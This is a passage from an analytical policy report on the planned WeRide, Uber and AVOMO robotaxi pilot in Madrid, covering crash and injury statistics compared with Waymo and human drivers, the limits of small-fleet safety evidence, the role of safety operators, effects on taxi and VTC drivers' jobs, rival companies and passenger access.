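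The only WeRide crash in the available reports was minor, and the source is weak. Mid-East.Info's *WeRide Autonomous Vehicle Involved in Minor Collision at Abu Dhabi DRIFTx 2025* cited eyewitnesses who said that a human driver moved into the path of a WeRide test vehicle during an event at a racing circuit. Waymo's crashes are well known because American companies must report them to a federal database that anyone can download. The UAE and China don't appear to have a public equivalent, so the lack of other reports doesn't show that WeRide's cars rarely crash.

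No figures are available for stoppages or interventions either. WeRide has one remote worker for every 40 cars in China, so the cars probably don't need help constantly. But a worker who spent two minutes on each request could still answer 30 an hour, or about nine per car in a 12-hour day, and the true number could be anywhere below that.

### Failures in other fleets

The failures of other robotaxi fleets show what AVOMO and WeRide should prepare for. In May 2025 a Pony.ai robotaxi in Beijing malfunctioned and made an emergency stop with nobody inside, according to OECD's *Pony.ai Robotaxi Fire Incident in Beijing* (2025). Pony.ai said in a statement carried by WKZO, an American radio station, that staff arrived within two minutes and that the car caught fire while they were dealing with it. The stop apparently went well, and the danger came afterwards. After a similar failure in Madrid,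 AVOMO's staff would have to approach the damaged van and keep passers-by away from it.

Bad weather can stop a whole fleet at once. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service because floods had "stumped" its robotaxis, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). AVOMO looks after Waymo's cars in that city, so it may have learned something about recovering stranded vehicles.

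A serious crash can threaten an entire programme. On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi from the Chinese company Hello hit two people in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, and video showed one of them trapped underneath. An industry insider told Caixin Global that it might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury (*Robotaxi crash in Hunan stokes fears of regulatory backlash*, 2025).

American companies have already experienced such a backlash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. One was the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018. In the other, a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path in 2023.

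Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over, so a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safe caused further harm. Spain's draft rule on leaving the carriageway before stopping would therefore need an exception for a van that may have someone underneath it.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, but one crash can also reveal a design fault that needs fixing at once, even if the overall rate is low.

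### Waymo's cars compared with human drivers

The best recent independent comparison is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They compared Waymo's crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars drove about 80 million km in that period with nobody in the driver's seat.

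The main difficulty was that companies had to report even tiny knocks, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo had 0.80 crashes per million km, compared with 2.52 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.17 and 0.93, or 81% fewer for Waymo. Both comparisons exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

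Waymo's own comparison covers over five times the distance, 437 million km up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people don't report, which makes the human injury rate two and a half times the one IIHS used. But Waymo's count of its own injury crashes is also much higher than the IIHS count, so the two comparisons find almost the same percentage reduction in injury crashes.

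Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 41 million km in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average driver. The reduction was 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

Critics object that the average human driver is too low a standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that doing better than the average does not make a service "safe", but defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive.

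For Madrid, a sober professional driver would be a better comparison, because the robotaxis would mostly replace taxis and VTCs. The EU's approval rules also refer to "comparable transport services". But Waymo says no public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash types.

Empty cars also make the injury figures for driverless cars look better. Almost half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no one inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) looked at how often the more serious crashes caused an injury. The share was 66% for cars with human drivers and 28% for driverless cars, but 44% for driverless cars with someone inside. Jang concluded that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This weakens the injury comparison more than the 68% figure, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

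Another weakness is that the companies supply both the distances and the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against data on which part of each car was hit. In 26 crashes, the data indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang attributes this to the way operators word their reports. The IIHS researchers read the reports themselves and may have done better, but the result is a good reason for the DGT to examine video and sensor data from any crash in Madrid as well as AVOMO's account.

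None of these objections comes close to cancelling out Waymo's advantage. There is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than the average driver in these cities.

### Why Waymo's results don't apply to WeRide

Waymo uses its own software, sensors and maps, so its record can't show how the GXR will drive. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new places. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, although Streetsblog USA suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain part of the difference.

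Cruise's record shows that the label "Level 4" guarantees little about safety. Its cars drove in San Francisco during the same period as Waymo's, but it had to stop its driverless service in October 2023. A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, compared the crash rates of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in the city. IIHS had to leave Cruise out of its own rate comparison because, as its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Neither driverless mileage nor a crash count is available for WeRide.

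### What a fleet of 20 cars can show

Suppose the 20 vans in Madrid each drive 150 km a day with the software in control, covering 270,000 km in 90 days, and nobody gets hurt.

Driving 270,000 km without an injury crash offers limited reassurance, because the record is still reasonably consistent with a rate as high as one every 90,000 km. If injury crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none in *d* kilometres is e^(−*rd*). That chance falls to 5% when *rd* is about 3, so the highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean record is about 3/*d*, or 3/270,000 here.

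In the absence of a comparable figure for Madrid, we can use the human injury rate from the IIHS study as a rough benchmark. It works out at one injury crash per 1.08 million km. By that benchmark, the clean record would still be consistent with a system that has injury crashes 12 times as often as an average American driver.

| To show with 95% confidence that the injury-crash rate is below... | Crash-free distance needed | 20 cars | 200 cars |
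|---|---|---|---|
| One per 90,000 km | 270,000 km | 90 days | 9 days |
| One per million km | 3 million km | 1,000 days | 100 days |
| The American human rate (0.93 per million km) | 3.2 million km | 1,080 days | 108 days |
| Waymo's rate in the IIHS study (0.17 per million km) | 17 million km | Almost 16 years | 19 months |

These are the shortest possible times because they assume no injury crashes. One injury crash would raise the distance needed to match the human rate from 3.2 to 5.1 million km.

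Average American drivers would have about a 78% chance of driving 270,000 km without an injury crash, and a system four times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance. A good system would therefore probably get through its first three months in Madrid without an injury crash, but quite possibly so would a bad one.

Waymo's results in Austin show this problem in practice. In the IIHS study, its cars had two crashes there in roughly 900,000 km, more than three times the distance in the example above. Their crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real.

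The comparison also depends on the benchmark chosen. Waymo's adjusted figures for human drivers range from one injury crash per 830,000 km in Phoenix to one per 240,000 km in San Francisco. At the San Francisco rate, human drivers would be in about one injury crash over the 270,000 km. The DGT and the city would need to use local crash records and traffic counts to calculate a rate for the streets where the vans drive.

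WeRide could provide better evidence much sooner by publishing its Middle East data. If half of its 600 robotaxis there each drove 150 km a day without an operator, they would cover 3.2 million km in 72 days. The roads are different from Madrid's, but the data would at least come from WeRide's own system.

### What the safety operator hides

When a safety operator is on board, a crash-free record reflects both the software's performance and the operator's. If the GXR fails to detect a cyclist and the operator brakes in time, the crash count stays at zero.

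Suppose the operators take over once every 1,000 km, or 270 times in the 90 days, and 1% of those takeovers prevent an injury crash. The software alone would then have had about 2.7 injury crashes, or ten per million km, which is roughly 11 times the rate for human drivers in the United States. None of these crashes would appear in the official record.

Operators can also cause crashes. On 17 January 2026 an automated car hit a road divider in Punggol, a district of Singapore, while mapping the area with a safety operator on board, much as WeRide's vans are doing in Madrid. The car carried the logos of Pony.ai and the ComfortDelGro group's Zig platform, according to MS News' *Autonomous shuttle vehicle gets into accident in Punggol, no injuries reported*. Singapore's Land Transport Authority found that the car had moved into the next lane after detecting an object that was not on the road.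 The operator saw no reason for the lane change and took over, but could not complete the manoeuvre in time. According to a simulation, the car would probably have continued safely if the operator had not taken over.

AVOMO's partners could use the same method after each takeover, simulating what the van would have done by itself and counting the cases that end in a collision. This would give a much better idea of whether the operator could leave the van. Simulations can be wrong about how other people would have reacted, so someone outside the companies should check a sample.

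The takeover rate is also useful because takeovers are common enough to measure. With 270 in 90 days, the true rate would probably be within about 12% of the measured rate, and a real improvement over the following months would be visible.

The DGT's half-yearly reports will include takeovers, but the total alone could mislead. A nervous operator takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a company can lower the number by choosing easier streets or telling its staff to wait longer before intervening. The figures would be most informative if they covered the same routes under the same instructions and listed urgent takeovers separately from those made for convenience.

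Some operator interventions have little to do with crashes. *Inside Punggol’s Autonomous Shuttle Trial*, an account of a ride from the Singapore university SUTD, describes two automated shuttles that met on a narrow path. One shuttle's operator had to steer it out of the way. Nobody was in danger, but without an operator both shuttles might have stayed there until help came.

A van could get stuck on plenty of Madrid's streets. The companies should also publish how often this happens, how long the van blocks the road and whether it delays a bus or an ambulance. During the supervised phase, the operator should give the system a minute or two to free the van whenever it is safe to wait. If the operator steps in sooner, the companies won't find out how often the vans get stuck until there is nobody on board to move them.

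## Madrid's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and rival robotaxi companies

The 20 vans testing in Madrid are far too few to affect what the region's taxi and VTC drivers earn, and even 300 robotaxis would be about 1% of the market's vehicles. Drivers have more reason to worry about what follows the pilot, particularly since Waymo plans to start a driverless service in the region in 2027.

### The size of the market

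Spain now has 2.2 taxis for every ride-hailing car (VTC), down from 5.8 in 2018, according to the Público article *El transporte urbano entra en una nueva era con menos taxis* (Otero, 2026). The VTC share of the combined fleet has risen from about 15% to 31% in eight years, while the number of taxi licences has slowly fallen. Otero described relations between the two trades as still difficult but much calmer than before. Spain has more taxis and fewer VTCs per inhabitant than other countries in southern Europe.

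These ratios appear to be national, and the VTC share is probably higher in Madrid, one of Spain's main VTC markets. A reasonable estimate for the region is 25,000 vehicles, with a little over 15,000 taxis and nearly 10,000 VTCs. This is not an official count, but the result changes little if the true total is 20,000 or 30,000.

| Robotaxis | If the region has 20,000 taxis and VTCs | If it has 25,000 | If it has 30,000 |
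|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (WeRide's test vans) | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| 36 (WeRide's and Waymo's permits together) | 0.18% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The number of drivers is higher than the number of cars, because some cars work more than one shift a day.

Robotaxis could make up a small share of the region's fleet and still be a large share of the cars in one district. If the companies kept 300 robotaxis in the current 25-square-kilometre test zone, the density would be 12 per square kilometre. A fleet of 25,000 taxis and VTCs would average about 41 per square kilometre if spread evenly over the city of Madrid, but the real figure in Alcobendas and Hortaleza is probably much lower because drivers gather in the centre, at the stations and at the airport. A driver who depends on those northern districts could lose a noticeable number of trips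 long before the regional figures changed.

### A cap of 100, and whose cars the robotaxis would replace

The regional government has apparently tried to avoid a new conflict with the taxi trade by limiting the number of robotaxis. In July, *Madrid se prepara para tener robotaxis este otoño* (Vallejo, 2026), citing the online newspaper El Confidencial, reported that the region would issue no new VTC licences. Companies would instead reuse up to 100 existing ones and obtain an additional permit for autonomous transport. Rueda's figure of 100 authorised vehicles probably refers to the same cap.

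If the region keeps to this plan, each robotaxi will replace a VTC, and the number of cars for hire won't rise. That protects taxi owners better than new licences would. VTC drivers would probably be the first to lose work, including those at AVOMO's parent, Moove Cars, which Vallejo says is supplying the licences for the pilot. Taxi drivers could still face more competition, because a driverless car can run for longer hours than the VTC it replaces.

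The cap would also conflict with the companies' promise of "hundreds" of robotaxis. WeRide, Uber and AVOMO would need the region to raise the cap even if they received all 100 licences, and Vallejo wrote that the region would divide the licences among operators. An equal split among three operators would give each 33 cars.

Vallejo also reported that Uber owns 30% of Moove Cars. If so, Uber would have some protection whether passengers rode in robotaxis or in cars with drivers, but the drivers would not.

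### What drivers' groups and companies have said

The main objection is about jobs. Diario de Navarra's *Los robotaxis ponen en jaque al sector en España* (2026), a report from the Colpisa news agency published on 25 October, reported that the trade believes employment is at risk and that the companies expect robotaxis to cost less than drivers. Both sides agree that the savings come largely from not paying someone to drive.

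Taxi groups also object to how the authorities are introducing the cars. *Malaga's taxi drivers oppose arrival of driverless ride-hailing vehicles* (Lillo, 2026) reported on 3 December that the association Élite Taxi Costa del Sol had accused Málaga's city council of using the city as a "testing ground" for a multinational operator. In Madrid, a similar complaint would apply more to the regional government than to the city council, because the region is a partner in the pilot and would also decide how many robotaxis may carry paying passengers.

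The call in El Español for immediate regulation differs from a demand to keep robotaxis out. Early rules could help taxi owners by capping the number of robotaxis before companies invest in large fleets. They could also help the companies, which can't easily find buyers for hundreds of vans while the cap and the licence conditions are uncertain.

The regional government has responded to drivers mainly by pointing to the cap. It has also argued that automated cars could reduce accidents and improve traffic flow. Neither argument helps a VTC driver whose employer transfers the licence to a robotaxi. A fuller response would need to include retraining or a guarantee of other work. AVOMO's parent is well placed to offer both, because it employs the drivers and will presumably help to staff the robotaxis.

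Unions elsewhere have used much larger numbers. Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* reports that delegates at a conference of Britain's GMB union heard that automated vehicles put the jobs of over 300,000 private-hire drivers at risk. The delegates agreed to call for laws to protect drivers from job losses and lower earnings. The 300,000 appears to cover most of Britain's private-hire workforce, so it is better read as the number of drivers exposed than as a forecast of job losses by a particular date. Lower earnings may matter more in the next few years, because drivers can keep working and still lose some of the best-paid trips.

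### How much work robotaxis take from drivers

Counting the trips robotaxis make is much easier than counting the trips they take from drivers. Caba Díaz (2026) reported in *El taxi sin conductor llega a Madrid* that Waymo has over 4,000 vehicles in 15 large American cities and provides more than 500,000 trips a week. That is about 18 trips per car per day, close to WeRide's average of 21 in China.

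At Waymo's rate, 20 robotaxis in Madrid would make about 360 trips a day and 300 would make 5,400. If the region's 25,000 taxis and VTCs each made 12 trips a day, 5,400 trips would equal 1.8% of their total.

Some of those 5,400 passengers would otherwise have taken the metro or a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home, so taxi and ride-hailing drivers would lose fewer than 5,400 trips. Tourists and residents may also ride just to try the cars, which would make the first months a poor guide to later demand.

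The growth of VTCs is a partial precedent. Their share of the national fleet doubled in eight years, yet the number of taxis fell only slowly. Taxi owners can therefore survive a large new competitor, but they may have earned less than before. Licence counts are a poor measure of income, because an owner who has paid for a licence has a strong reason to keep working even when there are fewer passengers.

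The region or an independent researcher could measure the effect on Madrid's drivers quite well by starting before the paid service opens. They would need each driver's trips, hours and income for several months beforehand, and Uber has most of this information for its own drivers. They could then compare drivers who mostly work in the robotaxi zone with similar drivers elsewhere. If trips per hour fell by 5% inside the zone and by 1% outside it, the robotaxis would be a plausible cause of the four-percentage-point difference.

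The comparison would have to include people who stop driving. If robotaxis took a tenth of the trips in a district and a tenth of the drivers left, the remaining drivers would have as many trips each as before, and their average pay would look unaffected. Drivers can also move to other districts and reduce the income of those already working there, which would make the robotaxis' effect look smaller than it was.

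### The jobs a robotaxi fleet creates

Robotaxis need more workers than ordinary VTCs during the supervised phase, but fewer once the operators leave the cars. The table below estimates the staff needed to run 300 cars for 12 hours a day, seven days a week, if each employee works 40 hours a week. It uses AVOMO's ratio of one specialist for every two cars in the United States and WeRide's ratio of one remote worker for every 40 cars in China.

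| Job | 300 ordinary VTCs | 300 supervised robotaxis | 300 driverless robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers or on-board operators | 630 | 630 | 0 |
| Depot and fleet staff | Not included | 150 | 150 |
| Remote support | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **630** | **796** | **166** |

The driverless fleet would employ about a quarter as many people as the VTCs it replaced. The loss would be somewhat greater than the 464-job difference, because VTC fleets already employ people to clean and repair cars, and some of the 150 depot jobs would replace theirs. With a cap of 100 cars, the same calculation gives 210 drivers before and 55 robotaxi staff afterwards.

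VTC drivers are obvious candidates to become on-board operators. They already drive for a living and know the streets, and most should easily meet the DGT's requirements. But the companies plan to eliminate the job as soon as they safely can, so drivers who take it may need other work later.

Depot work is likely to last longer. These jobs will be local, although they may need different skills and pay differently from driving. Remote support can be done from outside Madrid. *Madrid se llena de taxis sin conductor* (Ruiz, 2026) linked to an earlier article on the same motoring site whose headline was about people helping Waymo's cars remotely, and whose web address mentioned workers in the Philippines. This is weak evidence, but the region could ask each company where its remote staff will work before counting those jobs as local.

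### Waymo's plans for Madrid

Waymo announced on 20 October that it would begin manual driving in Madrid within weeks and offer driverless rides there in 2027. Its cars are electric Jaguar I-PACEs. Waymo will first test in Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe, which lies south of the capital, and it intends to add other towns, according to Luis A. The tests will run day and night.

From there, Waymo plans to go through much the same stages as WeRide. The main difference is that Waymo has named a year for driverless service, while WeRide, Uber and AVOMO have given a target only for supervised rides.

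WeRide and Uber may therefore be the first to charge passengers, and Waymo the first to offer paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat. However, Waymo faces the same unfinished Spanish rules as WeRide, so its 2027 target will be hard to meet without new legislation or a special exemption. If the region's reported licence plan applies to everyone, Waymo will also need a company willing to let it use VTC licences.

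Waymo would enter with a larger fleet than WeRide's roughly 2,300 robotaxis and far better published safety evidence. It can also work with fewer partners because it develops the driving system and has its own passenger app. But Madrid is one of many new cities for Waymo. Caba Díaz listed London, Tokyo, Munich, Singapore and Toronto among the others, and a delay in one of them could draw engineers away from Spain.

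Waymo's first driverless rides in Madrid may not be open to everyone. On 14 October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now use its app, months after it carried its first passengers in those cities. Waymo could also delay public access in Madrid and still say that it had launched in 2027.

### Uber as Waymo's partner and competitor

Uber and AVOMO are Waymo's partners in Austin and Atlanta, but in Madrid they are working with WeRide and will compete with Waymo. Browning reported that Uber also works with two of Waymo's competitors in London, Wayve and Pony.ai.

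The arrangement makes sense for Uber, which brings passengers to other companies' self-driving cars. Uber earns money when someone books a Waymo ride through Uber, but it may lose a customer when someone books through Waymo's own app. Rueda wrote that Waymo would use its own app in Madrid, and Waymo's announcement also suggests this, since it invited people to sign up with Waymo for updates. Working with several suppliers gives Uber some protection if Waymo no longer needs it.

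Uber's view of driverless cars can therefore depend on who would benefit. In *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, Sellers (2026) reported in September that Uber had sided with a union in the United States, and argued that Uber was really concerned about Waymo, not workers. Madrid's drivers should be cautious about relying on Uber. It might support a strict cap that kept Waymo out, then ask for a higher one once WeRide was ready to expand.

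### Bolt, Cabify and Tesla

Bolt is further behind. It announced on 21 October that it would start a programme in 2027 with cars from the American manufacturer Lucid and driving software from Nvidia. Luis A. reported that the cars will first collect data to develop and test the system, so paid robotaxi rides would come later. Bolt aims to prepare for at least 25,000 vehicles overall, but that figure is little guide to its plans for Madrid. Its VTC business already gives it passengers and an app in the city, which a new entrant would have to build up.

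Cabify's plans are much less clear, and there is too little public detail to say when its own service might start or whose technology it would use. Dans mentioned it in June among the companies announcing deployments or tests, and Vallejo named it as a contender in July. As a large Spanish VTC company, Cabify could be useful to a foreign developer that needs passengers and licences.

Tesla's Spanish test permit is for driver assistance, not robotaxis. Ruiz linked to an article suggesting that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was interested in Madrid, but Tesla shouldn't count as a robotaxi competitor there yet because it has no plan with a fleet and a date.

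Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Browning that Madrid could help prove the commercial model, while London would be a test of the technology. He may be right, but a busy robotaxi can still lose money, so outsiders will learn whether the model works only if the companies publish revenue and costs as well as trips.

### What passengers might gain

**Price.** Lower running costs for robotaxis do not have to mean lower fares. In Austin, for example, Uber charges its ordinary fares for them. On the earlier assumptions about one car's day in Madrid, the fare for a driverless ride could fall from €15 to just under €8 before the car lost money, but that would leave nothing for WeRide's fee or AVOMO's profit.

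With only a few dozen vans, the companies could fill them at the normal price and would have little reason to cut fares that far. They would face more pressure to do so if several large fleets were competing. A company might also sell rides below cost to win customers, so low fares in the first year would be weak evidence of what passengers will pay later.

**Waiting time and area.** A small fleet can't offer both short waits and a large service area. If the available cars are scattered at random with a density of *λ* per square kilometre, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√*λ*). Suppose half the fleet is free at any time, the route by road is 1.4 times the straight-line distance and the cars average 20 km/h.

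With ten free vans in the 25-square-kilometre test zone, the nearest would be about three minutes away on average. If the same ten were spread over the whole city, it would be 16 minutes away. With 150 free cars, out of a fleet of 300, the city-wide average would fall to about four minutes. The first service is therefore likely to cover only a small area, although these figures leave out rush hours and the time a passenger spends finding the van.

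The Uber app could make this limit less annoying by sending a VTC when no robotaxi is near or the destination is outside the zone. A company that relied only on its own robotaxis would have to decline the trip or ask the passenger to wait. Uber will still need human drivers in Madrid as long as the robotaxis can't cover the whole region.

Competition might widen the service area in Madrid. Waymo said in October that it was adding nearly 650 square kilometres across five American service areas within a week, though it already had cars in service there. Its Las Vegas zone covers about 62 square kilometres, and it had only just begun serving the airport there. A similar extension to Madrid's Barajas airport, which is close to WeRide's test zone, would be valuable to passengers but unwelcome to the many taxi drivers who depend on airport trips.

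**Access for disabled people.** Robotaxis could help people who can't drive but can get into an ordinary car by themselves. In Waymo's October announcement, Scott Young, who chairs the board of a Florida organisation for blind people, said the service gives its clients "their independence back". The head of a San Diego foundation for older people made a similar point. Waymo chose these statements, so they are better evidence of what some riders value than of how well the service works for disabled passengers in general.

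A blind passenger still has to find the right car, and without a driver or operator, nobody will be there to help when it stops on the wrong side of a busy road. An older passenger may need an arm to lean on or help with a suitcase. The on-board operator in WeRide's first phase could help, but only if AVOMO makes this part of the job and the operator can safely leave the driver's seat. If operators do help, removing them would make the service worse for these passengers, even if the van drove just as well.

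Wheelchair users need a suitable vehicle as well as suitable software. Waymo's I-PACE is an ordinary car and can't carry someone who remains seated in a wheelchair. The GXR would be easier to adapt, but WeRide, Uber and AVOMO have not announced wheelchair-accessible vans for Madrid. The region could require some from the start as a condition of the robotaxi permits. It should also require the companies to report waiting times for those vans separately, because the overall average could be short even if passengers who need a ramp wait much longer.
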